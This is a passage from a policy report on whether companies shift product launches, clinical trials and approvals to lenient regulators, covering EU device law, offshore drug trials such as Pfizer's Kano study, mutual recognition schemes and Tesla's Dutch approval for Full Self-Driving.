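| US | 22% | 62% |

The surveys had different respondents, and the 2022 figures cover only standard medical technology. Kramer and colleagues also judged the older surveys of this kind to be poorly done, with small samples. Still, differences this large are unlikely to be due only to who responded.

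MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024) reports similar results from 138 device makers. Since the new law began to apply, the share choosing the EU for a first launch had fallen by 33% among large companies and 19% among small and medium-sized ones. The key findings don't give the starting shares or specify whether these falls are percentages or percentage points. If 60% of large companies had once chosen the EU, a fall of 33 percent would leave 40%, while a fall of 33 percentage points would leave 27%.

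MedTech Europe is the industry's trade association and wants the law changed, so its members had a reason to stress the damage. BCG is a consultancy with clients in the industry it surveyed. Both surveys asked companies about their choices and plans, but didn't compare actual launch dates before and after 2021, as researchers have done for drugs.

### Strictness, delay or an easier America?

MedTech Europe's survey provides some evidence that the new law was stricter in substance. Half of the device makers surveyed had at least one certificate refused or significantly delayed because a notified body challenged their clinical evidence.

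But much of the extra time was spent waiting. Notified bodies took an average of 21.8 months to assess a device's technical file, and companies reported that more than half of the total assessment time passed before the review began or while they waited for the certificate. That would be roughly 11 months in which nobody was examining the device. When MedTech Europe asked 96 companies what would help them most, 28 mentioned clear and consistent requirements and 27 mentioned predictable timelines.

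The months that Grennan and Town recommended would have been spent on trials, which produce information for doctors. The same time in a queue delays a product just as much without producing any information. A company deciding where to launch would want to avoid both, so the order of launches can't show whether trials or queues led it to launch elsewhere.

The United States was also becoming more attractive to device makers. The FDA had been trying to get companies to launch there first. RAPS's *CDRH touts success in exceeding strategic priorities* reports that in 2020, 62% of surveyed makers of novel devices intended to launch in the United States first or at the same time as in other major markets. That was a year before Europe's law applied, although companies had known since 2017 that it was coming. The FDA credits its own efforts for much of a fivefold rise in yearly authorisations. Johnson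 and colleagues also mention Brexit and pressure on European prices.

As with drugs, the choice of destination also suggests that companies would accept a demanding review if they knew what it required and how long it would take. Some chose the United States even though it still required proof that high-risk devices were effective. This argument is weaker for moderate-risk devices. The 510(k) route usually requires no clinical trial, so America may now be the more lenient place for many of them. The published survey results don't separate the two kinds of device.

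### Europe is loosening the rules again

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. According to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), an evaluation had concluded that the regulation caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays for patients. In a presentation to IMDRF (2026), an international forum of device regulators, the EU acknowledged that some devices had become unavailable, especially innovative and niche ones.

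The European Commission's proposal would put some devices in lower risk classes, end the requirement to renew certificates every five years and create a route for breakthrough devices, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. It would also simplify the requirements for clinical evidence and reduce the role of notified bodies, according to *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026.

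The Commission also wanted to exempt medical devices that contain AI from most of the AI Act. The Council and Parliament rejected the exemption in an agreement on 7 May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. These devices remain subject to the Act's full duties for high-risk systems, though the Commission may limit those duties where device law gives equal protection.

### What the reversal shows about cause

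If companies change their plans after rules change, that is better evidence of cause than a fixed difference between two countries. Europe's size and distance from America barely changed in 2021, so they can't explain why its appeal fell. Companies' complaints about the regulation also support the connection. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that rules affect where companies launch devices first, but not to say how much of the shift is due to Europe's law and how much to the FDA's improvements.

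The European device case is weaker evidence of review avoidance. Before 2021, high-risk devices met the first two parts of the test: Europe required less proof, and the devices it received earlier went on to have more alerts and recalls. The only evidence for the third part is a general pattern and executives' stated preference for a faster, more predictable system. Some companies probably went to Europe because they could not have proved that their devices worked, but others would have gone there to save three years even with excellent proof.

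If Europe shortened the wait but kept its demands for evidence, and first launches then returned, delay would be the likely reason they had left. The Commission's proposal would ease both at once, so even a large return of first launches would not show whether they had left because of the delay or the demands for evidence.

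## Are clinical trials moved abroad to escape oversight?

Companies often test drugs abroad. Possible reasons include lighter oversight, lower costs, faster recruitment and tax incentives. Oversight failed badly in two trials, one in Nigeria in 1996 and one on the Caribbean island of St Kitts in 2016. The main restraint on companies is that they need evidence that regulators in their target market will accept, so a careless trial abroad may be useless to them.

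### How much testing happens abroad?

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined the drugs and biologics (such as vaccines) that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. The resulting report, *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), found that 97 of the 121 applications with usable records (80%) contained data from foreign trials, and ten contained no American data.

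| | United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trials | 67,169 (22%) | 232,532 (78%) |
| Trial sites | 5,459 (46%) | 6,485 (54%) |
| Sites the FDA inspected | 102 (1.9%) | 45 (0.7%) |

A single Swedish trial of almost 83,000 people inflates the foreign share. Without it, about 69% of participants would have been abroad. For drugs alone, the share was 57%.

Western Europe had 60% of the foreign sites and Central and South America had 7%, which suggests that companies weren't mainly looking for weak oversight. But some Latin American sites were very large. Excluding the Swedish trial, Central and South America had roughly 60,000 trial participants and Western Europe had about 52,000.

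These inspection rates are per site, and a big trial has many sites. If the FDA picked sites at random, the chance that it would inspect at least one site in a 50-site trial would be about 62% at the American rate and 30% at the foreign rate. In practice, the FDA favoured sites with many patients, but it inspected none in Peru, which had the fourth-largest number of people in these trials. It also inspected none in Denmark or Norway, which have their own regulators, so a lack of FDA inspections doesn't mean that a trial had no oversight.

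China has since become a much bigger location for trials. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* reports that its share of phase 1 trials, the first small tests of a drug's safety and dose in people, passed the American share in 2021. In 2024, China registered more than 7,100 trials of all kinds, 39% of the world total. Australia has one of the highest numbers of trials per person. Martin Makary, then head of the FDA, said in April 2026 that China had been starting four times as many phase 1 trials as the United States since at least 2024, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026).

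These figures don't measure how many trials companies have moved, since they include Chinese companies testing drugs for Chinese patients. The number of drug-development programmes worldwide also grew, from 10,417 in 2015 to 18,999 in 2024, according to a JAMA study described in Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*. China could therefore gain many trials without the United States losing any.

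### Why companies go

Glickman and colleagues (2009), in *Ethical and Scientific Implications of the Globalization of Clinical Research*, found that the 20 largest American drug companies ran a third of their trials entirely abroad. Companies do this partly because some countries require local trials before approving a drug, and partly to save money. Glickman and colleagues cited an executive's estimate that a leading Indian hospital charged less than a tenth as much per patient as a second-tier American one. They also doubted that regulators and ethics committees in some developing countries could supervise trials properly.

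Speed is harder to separate from oversight. Makary said companies wait an average of about 380 days between first requesting a meeting with the FDA and getting permission for a trial, compared with 220 in China. The FDA's formal review takes only 30 of those days, after which the company may start unless the agency objects. China has a similar system of implied approval, so its rules aren't looser in that respect.

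Makary mainly blamed slow contract negotiations with hospitals, repeated ethics reviews and an inconsistent FDA process, according to PharmTech (2026). Hospital contracts are not part of government review. But DCRI (2026), a brief from a meeting on phase 1 trials, also blames early FDA feedback that goes beyond whether a trial is safe to begin. A company that goes abroad to avoid such feedback escapes some scrutiny, even if it only wants to save time.

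Companies also look for patients who have not yet taken any drug for their disease, because earlier treatment can make a trial's results harder to interpret. Such patients are easier to find where few people can afford treatment. Poverty also makes their consent less voluntary, since joining a trial may be their only way to see a doctor.

*A time for new north–south relationships in global health* calls "more tolerant regulatory and ethical barriers" a fundamental reason for moving trials to poorer countries. That may be true of some trials, but trial counts can't establish it, because poorer countries tend to have lower costs and more untreated patients as well as weaker oversight. To isolate the effect of oversight, researchers would need to compare countries that differ in oversight but are otherwise alike, much as Danzon and colleagues isolated the effect of drug prices by studying medicines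 with a single approval for the whole EU.

### Australia's notification scheme

Australia attracts early trials with a system in which the national regulator does little before a trial starts. Under its Clinical Trial Notification scheme, a company takes these steps:

1. It submits its trial plan to a human research ethics committee, a panel that examines the science, the risks and how the researchers will obtain consent.
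2. It gets approval from the hospital or clinic that will host the trial.
3. It notifies the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the national regulator, and can then begin.

*HHS Budget Hearings Offer Rare Opportunity to Reform FDA* explains that the regulator's role is largely administrative. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, the American advocacy group that published it, wants the United States to copy the scheme.

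According to DCRI, a company can start a trial in Australia within 70 days of finishing its trial plan. DCRI also mentions moderate costs, a substantial tax incentive and a "remarkable safety record". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, considers Australian trials faster and cheaper than American ones, and no less safe. Both organizations want American trials to start sooner, and neither based its judgment on a controlled comparison of injuries in the two countries.

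A company that runs a trial in Australia avoids a review by the national regulator, but an independent committee still has to examine the trial before anyone takes the drug. The committee may review a new kind of drug as well as a government office would if it understands the drug, but it may miss a serious risk if it doesn't, or if its hospital needs the income from trials.

### Pfizer's trial in Kano

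In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic in northern Nigeria, Pfizer tested a new antibiotic called Trovan on sick children at a hospital in Kano. It gave Trovan to 100 children and an established drug, ceftriaxone, to another 100. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group, according to PRI's *Pfizer pays Nigerian drug trial victims* (2011).

Families later sued Pfizer in the United States. The Second Circuit's *Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc* (2009), an appeals court ruling, sets out their allegations, which the judges had to assume were true at that stage:

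- Pfizer did not tell the families that Trovan was experimental, or that Doctors Without Borders was offering an established treatment free of charge at the same site.
- Pfizer knew that Trovan had damaged joints and livers in animals.
- It gave the other group too little ceftriaxone, to make Trovan look better.
- Nigerian officials backdated the letter of ethics approval, and the hospital had no ethics committee on the date it carried.
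- The team left after about two weeks without providing follow-up care.

Deseret News' *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial* reports that a Nigerian panel called the test "an illegal trial of an unregistered drug" and concluded that Pfizer never had the government's authorisation. The participants' families alleged that the government gave permission and worked with Pfizer. On either account, no independent body had properly examined the trial.

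The death counts alone don't show that Trovan was more dangerous than ceftriaxone. But if Pfizer gave too little ceftriaxone, the comparison is worthless and some of the six deaths in that group may have been avoidable. The families also said the trial left many other children blind, deaf, paralysed or brain-damaged. Pfizer has always maintained that meningitis caused the deaths and injuries.

In 2009, Pfizer settled with the state of Kano for $75 million. The money included $35 million for trial participants and $30 million for local health care (Todd, 2009, *Pfizer Settles Drug Testing Case With Nigerian State for $75 Million*). The first four families received $175,000 each in 2011, fifteen years after their children died.

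It is less certain that Pfizer went to Kano to escape oversight. It needed many children with meningitis quickly, and Kano had an epidemic. Weak oversight better explains what Pfizer could do there than why it went.

Pfizer's interest in the American market did not protect the children either. According to the families, the company ran the trial to win FDA approval for treating children. The trial in Kano had been over for two years when the FDA approved Trovan in 1998, for adults only. The agency later restricted the drug to emergency care after reports of liver failure.

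### The herpes vaccine trial on St Kitts

The motive is much clearer in the case of William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University who had made a herpes vaccine from a live, weakened virus. He had cancer, and wrote on his blog that submitting to FDA oversight would take years. KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched ‘Rogue’ Trial* reports that he acknowledged in his consent forms that he was flouting the agency's rules.

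Between April and August 2016, Halford injected 20 people with the vaccine in a house on St Kitts. Most were Americans whom his company, Rational Vaccines, had flown in. Neither the FDA nor an ethics committee monitored the trial. KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules* reports that Halford went offshore after failing to get federal funding and an ethics committee. The government of St Kitts and Nevis said nobody had approached it about the trial, according to Scientific American.

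One participant reported ringing in his ears and slurred speech that persisted into the following year. Another had an "excruciating" 30-day herpes outbreak. A third said the vaccine had ended his severe outbreaks and saved his life. It's hard to know what the vaccine did to any of them, because nobody independent recorded the results. Halford also stopped sending questionnaires to two people who said he had dropped them from the trial.

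Halford died in June 2017. Investors, including the billionaire Peter Thiel, put $7 million into the research. By April 2018, the FDA had opened a criminal investigation, four people with knowledge of it told KFF Health News. In 2013, Halford had also injected people in hotel rooms in Illinois, where the FDA clearly had authority. KFF Health News reported in *Participants in rogue herpes vaccine research take legal action* that three people sued the company, two of them from the Caribbean trial.

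Halford's case meets the three-part test for review avoidance, if that test covers trials as well as sales. The United States required a review that he did not face on St Kitts, he took an early and risky product there, and he explained why. But the case is unusual. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, could not think of another in which American researchers had worked abroad without setting up an ethics committee. Halford also brought his patients with him, so most of the people he put at risk were from the United States, whose rules he was avoiding.

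### What evidence will the FDA accept?

American law bars companies from shipping an unapproved drug across state lines. To test one in the United States, a company has to apply for an exemption, and the FDA has 30 days to object. A trial held entirely abroad needs no exemption. The HHS Office of Inspector General warned that the FDA might therefore be unaware of some early trials while they were under way.

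The FDA's power comes later, when the company wants to use the results. It accepts foreign data only from trials that followed good clinical practice, an international standard meant to protect participants and make the data credible. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026) summarises the main requirements: an independent ethics committee must approve the trial before it starts and keep reviewing it, participants must freely consent, and the FDA must be able to inspect the site if it considers this necessary. After an inspection, the agency can reject the data from one patient, one site or a whole trial.

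The rules are stricter for an application that relies on foreign data alone. *FDA Approval*, an article about the cancer drug sintilimab, lists three conditions:

1. The data must apply to American patients and American medical practice.
2. The researchers who ran the trial must be of recognised competence.
3. The FDA must be able to check the data, by inspecting the site or in some other suitable way.

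Ethics review and consent protect the people in the trial, while the condition about American patients protects future users in the United States. A company can therefore treat every participant well and still fail to meet that condition.

### The vote on sintilimab

Sintilimab became the best-known test of that condition. The Chinese company Innovent and its American partner, Eli Lilly, wanted to sell it in the United States for a common type of lung cancer. They tested it in 48 hospitals, all in China, according to AgencyIQ's *External groups seek to chart course for global oncology trials*. After six months, 89.6% of patients given sintilimab with chemotherapy were alive, compared with 80.4% of those given a placebo with chemotherapy.

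The FDA put the application to a panel of outside advisers on 10 February 2022. It asked them only whether the companies should have to run more trials to show that the results applied to American patients and medical practice, not whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. The panel voted 14 to 1 in favor of requiring more trials, as Morrison Foerster's *FDA’s Loud and Clear Message* recounts. The FDA declined to approve the drug the following month.

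One problem was that the Chinese trial didn't compare sintilimab with pembrolizumab, a similar drug that American doctors could already prescribe and that helped patients live longer. OncLive's *ODAC votes against frontline sintilimab chemo for nonsquamous NSCLC* reports that this made panel members uncomfortable about approving sintilimab. American doctors needed to know whether sintilimab was at least as good as pembrolizumab, and the trial couldn't show that.

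Innovent had some reason to feel misled. It said it had relied on 2019 comments by Richard Pazdur, the head of the FDA's cancer centre. Pink Sheet's *Casualty Of Change?* reports that Pazdur replied that changes in treatment and in society had altered the agency's thinking. A rule about foreign evidence can influence where a company runs a trial only if the company knows before the trial begins how the regulator will apply the rule.

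The FDA still accepted Chinese data after the vote. In April 2025, it approved another Chinese cancer drug, penpulimab, based partly on a trial held only in China, after inspecting three of the trial's investigators. Penpulimab treats a cancer of the upper throat that is rare in the United States and much more common in southern China, so it is harder to insist on testing the drug mainly in Americans.

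### American policy in 2026

In September 2026, senior FDA officials said the agency would scrutinize foreign trials more closely. Goodwin reports that the agency will inspect more foreign sites, including those of phase 1 trials, and train its reviewers to spot unreliable data. It also plans to disclose when it can't get access to a site, or when access depends on "agreements the FDA cannot execute". The FDA has had an office in Beijing since 2008, but that doesn't guarantee it access to hospitals.

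The House Select Committee on the CCP publicised one such obstacle in November, in *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026). If inspectors can't check a site, the FDA can refuse its data, which hurts the company, but the agency still can't find out how the site treated its patients.

The officials wrote that "This is not protectionism", as quoted in BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. But Applied Clinical Trials reports that, besides safety, they worried about Americans losing the chance to take part in trials. To bring trials back to the United States, the government has also proposed halving the application fee for drugs with at least one phase 1 trial based there after 1 October 2027.

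The FDA is also trying to get medicines into human testing sooner. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) describes a scheme that pairs drug companies with research institutions. The Institute for Progress notes that Australia's system inspired the wider reforms. As with Europe's device reforms, if trials returned, that would not by itself show why companies had left, because some may come back for the proposed discount.

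### Trials that never reach the FDA

An FDA spokeswoman told KFF Health News that the agency has no jurisdiction over offshore trials that don't seek American approval. Agustín Fernández, who co-founded Rational Vaccines with Halford, planned to submit the St Kitts data to the FDA. If the agency was not receptive, he intended to continue testing in Mexico and Australia and to make the vaccine offshore. He said he hoped to set up an ethics committee for those trials, and Australia would have required one.

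Many companies have more ordinary reasons not to approach the FDA, such as too little money or a home market that is already large enough. This is probably common in China, since regulators elsewhere have approved so few Chinese-developed drugs. People in such a company's trials depend on their own country's regulator and ethics committee, however strict the FDA is.

A company that applies to sell a drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its trials of that drug, but most drugs that enter human testing never get that far. If a drug injures volunteers in a first trial abroad and the company abandons it, the FDA may never learn that the trial took place, even if the company had hoped to sell the drug in the United States.

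## When countries accept each other's approvals, does the weakest reviewer decide?

The weakest reviewer can decide for everyone if one approval is valid everywhere and the company chooses who gives it. That reviewer has much less power if other countries can examine the evidence and refuse. The FDA, for example, judges for itself which data from foreign drug trials to accept. A country that agrees to mutual recognition gives up some of this control in return for earlier access to products and less duplicated work.

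Such arrangements follow three main designs:

| Design | Effect of one country's approval elsewhere | Who can keep the product out |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recognition | It is valid in every participating country | At first, only the reviewer the company chose; other countries can step in later if they find a danger |
| Reliance | It gives other regulators evidence to use | Each country's own regulator |
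| Joint review | None, because several regulators examine one file together and each decides for its own country | Each country's own regulator |

Suppose, using invented figures, that five countries each have one reviewer, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous product. If one approval opens all five countries and the company can try each reviewer in turn, its chance of getting the product into all five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If each country decides for itself, the chance is 10% in any one country and 1 in 100,000 in all five. These figures assume that reviewers err independently, which they won't if they all read the same misleading file. A company that already knows which reviewer is lenient needs to apply only to that one.

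Separate decisions have a drawback too. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe product, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five countries goes without it.

### Certifiers that manufacturers choose and pay

The best-known example of automatic recognition is Europe's system of notified bodies, in which a certificate from one body is valid across the EU. Medical device makers choose and pay the body that reviews their product, so a body known for strictness may lose customers. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) quotes an email in which one notified body treated clinical data as commercially sensitive and described itself as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer".

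The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under a certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its file. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so the staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when around 300,000 women in dozens of countries had PIP implants. A British expert review concluded that PIP implants ruptured about twice as often as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

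PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV, but European law also required little of TÜV. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records unless it had signs that something was wrong. PIP's purchase records would have shown that it was buying too little medical gel. A Paris appeal court held TÜV negligent in 2021.

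PIP's fraud doesn't show that manufacturers look for lenient certifiers, but in 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested whether they could find one. The reporters invented a Chinese company and an all-metal hip implant, based on a design that its maker had withdrawn because it shed metal into patients' bodies. A Czech certifier was ready to approve the implant. An employee of a Slovak certifier told the reporters that the organization was on the side of manufacturers rather than patients. Because the reporters were looking for lenient certifiers, their result can't show how many in Europe would have agreed, but a manufacturer needs approval from only one.

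The EU tightened the system in 2013. Notified bodies had to start making unannounced visits, and joint teams from the European Commission and several member states began inspecting the notified bodies. The 2017 regulation kept both measures. It also bars manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same device and requires them to disclose earlier refusals, but they still choose and pay their notified body. After the regulation, many device makers turned to the United States for first launches.

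Outsiders have trouble telling whether certifiers have become stricter. Damkjær and colleagues reviewed 139 studies of device regulation, and only nine examined approval in the EU, largely because so little of the data is public. The public database planned under the regulation was still not fully working in June 2024.

### Ireland's lead on data protection

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment, usually its European headquarters. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland. The GDPR doesn't require approval before a launch, but the lead authority largely determines how closely anyone looks at the company. A cross-border case runs as follows:

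1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the authorities of the other countries affected.
2. They have four weeks to object.
3. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which every national authority sits, settles the dispute by vote.
4. The lead authority issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

The disputes that reached the Board are the best evidence that Ireland was lenient. In December 2020, Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. After the Board's ruling in 2021, the fine was €225 million. In 2023, Ireland wanted to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but did not want to fine the company. The Board insisted on a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

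The other authorities could correct these decisions only because Ireland had drafted them. They have nothing to object to until an investigation produces a draft. In 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The EU has since adopted deadlines for cross-border cases, generally 15 months, which apply from 2027.

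On the other side, the Irish authority has delayed AI products, including Google's Bard and Meta's assistant. Ireland had also imposed about €3.5 billion in GDPR fines by January 2025, far more than any other country, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The fines are weaker evidence than the delays, because Ireland supervises the largest companies and the Board made it increase some of the fines.

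Most of these companies also settled in Ireland before the GDPR applied, for ordinary reasons including low corporation tax and an English-speaking workforce. OpenAI arrived later and had no main establishment in the EU in March 2023, so any national authority could act against it alone. That month, Italy's authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there. In February 2024, OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for Europeans' data, which gave Ireland the lead in later cases. OpenAI may have done this for tax or staffing reasons, but it also meant the company would no longer face a separate investigation in each country.

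### What Europe took on trust about the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other under formal agreements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its own approval within weeks. EASA's engineers focused on features they considered new or unusual and left the rest, including MCAS, to the FAA. MCAS was software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading.

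Europe relied on the FAA, which had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had not given the FAA a full picture of how powerful MCAS had become. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then told the FAA that it would decide for itself whether to approve Boeing's changes, and that it would review all the flight controls, not just MCAS. EASA's pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The agency let it return to service in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA and on slightly different terms. For example, European crews may switch off a warning that shakes the control column when they know it is false.

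European passengers had been exposed to the same flaw as Americans because EASA had made too little use of its right to decide for itself. But EASA still had that right and the engineers to exercise it, so it did not have to wait for the FAA to change its mind.

### Britain's recognition procedure for medicines

In March 2023, Britain's finance minister promised "near automatic" approval of medicines that trusted foreign regulators had already approved. The scheme that began in January 2024, the International Recognition Procedure, is more cautious. A company can use an approval from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States. The British regulator, the MHRA, can still refuse the medicine, but it aims to decide within 60 days, or 110 days for older approvals and more complicated products.

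The scheme also excludes approvals that a foreign regulator granted by relying on someone else's review. Without that condition, several countries could approve a medicine that only one of them had examined. Similarly, Europe once accepted checks on the 737 MAX that the FAA had left to Boeing.

The list includes both fast and slow regulators, and a company may choose which approval to present. If a drug passed in one listed country and failed in another, the company would naturally present the approval. Whether Britain then becomes as lenient as the most lenient country on its list depends on how thoroughly the MHRA checks the drug in its 60-day review, but that review is also meant to save the agency work.

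### Project Orbis

The FDA runs Project Orbis, a joint review of promising cancer drugs that began in 2019 with Australia and Canada. Brazil, Britain, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland joined later. A company applies in several countries at about the same time. The regulators discuss the application and exchange their assessments, and then each makes its own decision.

In 2020, an FDA team led by Angelo de Claro published results for the first year. Companies had filed 60 applications, and the participating regulators had granted 38 approvals by the time of the count. The typical gap between filing in the United States and in a partner country was 0.6 months. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at the partner agencies.

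These results show that countries can nearly eliminate the launch lag while still making their own decisions. The study couldn't measure how much time Orbis saved, because it had no comparison group and the FDA selects drugs that regulators would probably have reviewed quickly anyway. Approval times also don't show whether the reviewers noticed more problems together than they would have separately. A small agency that reads the FDA's assessment while writing its own may adopt the FDA's opinion. And when several countries approve a drug almost simultaneously, none of them can first learn from what happened to patients elsewhere.

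### Tesla and the Dutch vehicle authority

The clearest AI case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and motorways while the driver watches the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, explains that carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles and US authorities check them later. In the EU, a national authority must approve a vehicle in advance, and its approval is normally valid in all 27 member states.

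FSD did not fit the existing European rules, so Tesla needed an exemption. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, explains that an applicant must show that its technology is at least as safe as those rules require. The authority that grants the exemption can allow the technology in its own country immediately. Other member states may then accept it provisionally, and a committee of all the member states votes on whether to authorise it across the EU.

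Tesla approached RDW in late 2024, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). Tesla's European headquarters are near Amsterdam, and it had already gone to RDW in 2015 for approval of Autopilot, an earlier system for motorways. Swedish officials later told the Dutch broadcaster Zembla that RDW and Tesla had "creatively interpreted" the rules for Autopilot. DutchNews' *Tesla’s Autopilot “approved in Netherlands through loophole”* (2025) adds that a whistleblower inside RDW had warned other countries. RDW acknowledged the internal disagreement but said Autopilot met the legal requirements.

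Tesla therefore had reason to expect a cooperative regulator. It also had more ordinary reasons for its choice, since it already knew the regulator and had its offices in the same country. No published document shows which mattered more.

RDW approved FSD as a driver-assistance system on 10 April 2026, after a review of more than 18 months. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over immediately, and they remain responsible. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 3,000 hours of testing by RDW and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. RDW also made Tesla report on the system's performance every month instead of once a year.

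When RDW approved FSD, it called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in an explanation written after a parliamentary debate in June, it said only that FSD was "at least as safe". It added that nearly 40,000 Dutch cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres without a relevant incident. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion kilometres driven, so ordinary cars would have about 0.1 deaths over that distance on average. We can therefore learn almost nothing about fatal crashes from FSD's record.

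Reuters journalists obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. In Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), they report that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch examination less intensive and had some success in setting its methods. Seven traffic-safety researchers told them that Tesla's European study provided no evidence for the company's claim that Full Self-Driving (FSD) prevents fatal crashes. The study compared professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners, and counted events such as honking instead of crashes. The Dutch regulator, RDW, replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine and doesn't compromise its independence. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, had already refused to reopen the approval after earlier criticism of Tesla's figures, according to DutchNews' *Minister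 won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

Other countries' regulators are relying heavily on the Dutch review to decide how to vote, but they haven't been able to check all of it. In April, RDW's general manager told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." At the time, RDW had not released the research behind its decision.

### The dispute over speeding

Four days after the Dutch decision, a Tesla manager was lobbying Sweden to approve FSD, although Swedish officials had not yet seen any documents. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) quotes emails in which Nordic regulators worried about icy roads, moose and drivers who use their phones. They also complained about the many messages from Tesla owners, whom Elon Musk had encouraged to press for approval. Some regulators were impressed, including a Danish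 official who wrote that the cars had done very well in Copenhagen's rush hour.

The most persistent disagreement was about speed. FSD let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by a chosen margin. On 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the EU committee recommending a vote against the system unless Tesla removed that option. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had nevertheless accepted FSD by mid-June. Estonia shared the concern about speeding but reasoned that the driver is responsible.

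Germany's transport ministry reached a compromise with Tesla in September under which the system could exceed the speed limit by up to 10% (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Tesla also offered to rename it Tesla Assisted Driving, because the ministry considered the old name misleading. On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved changes reducing the maximum margin in Europe from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a 50 km/h street, that lowers the system's maximum permitted speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h.

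So countries that had not accepted the Dutch approval secured a stricter product, which Dutch drivers also got. The new margin still depends on the car identifying the speed limit correctly, and a Belgian safety group found in September that it often misreads the signs.

Finland, one of the early sceptics, gave temporary permission about a week after RDW's announcement (Euronews, *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote*, 2026). People in the countries that accepted FSD early had therefore been sharing the road for months with a version that could speed much more. That resembles the second part of the test for review avoidance, in which an earlier version goes to the more lenient place. There is no direct evidence for the third part, that Tesla chose the Netherlands to escape a stricter examination.

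### The position in December 2026

The committee can authorise FSD throughout the EU if at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, vote in favour. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counts the 12 countries that had accepted FSD, after Italy did so in November, as 12 votes in favour. That count may be too high, because Estonia accepted FSD in June without deciding how it would vote.

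The population requirement is harder to meet. The 11 countries that had accepted FSD before Italy held just over 15% of the EU's people, according to *Tesla obtient un feu vert temporaire en Finlande* (Loupia, 2026). Italy adds about 13 percentage points. Germany supports approval but has not recognised the Dutch decision. It would add almost 19 points, bringing the total to about 47%. Supporters would still need, for instance, France and a few smaller countries, or Spain and Poland together.

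France and Sweden still had concerns in October. The trade newsletter EVwire had interpreted Sweden's latest position as support if Tesla proved the system safe, so the lower speed margin may be enough to win Sweden's vote.

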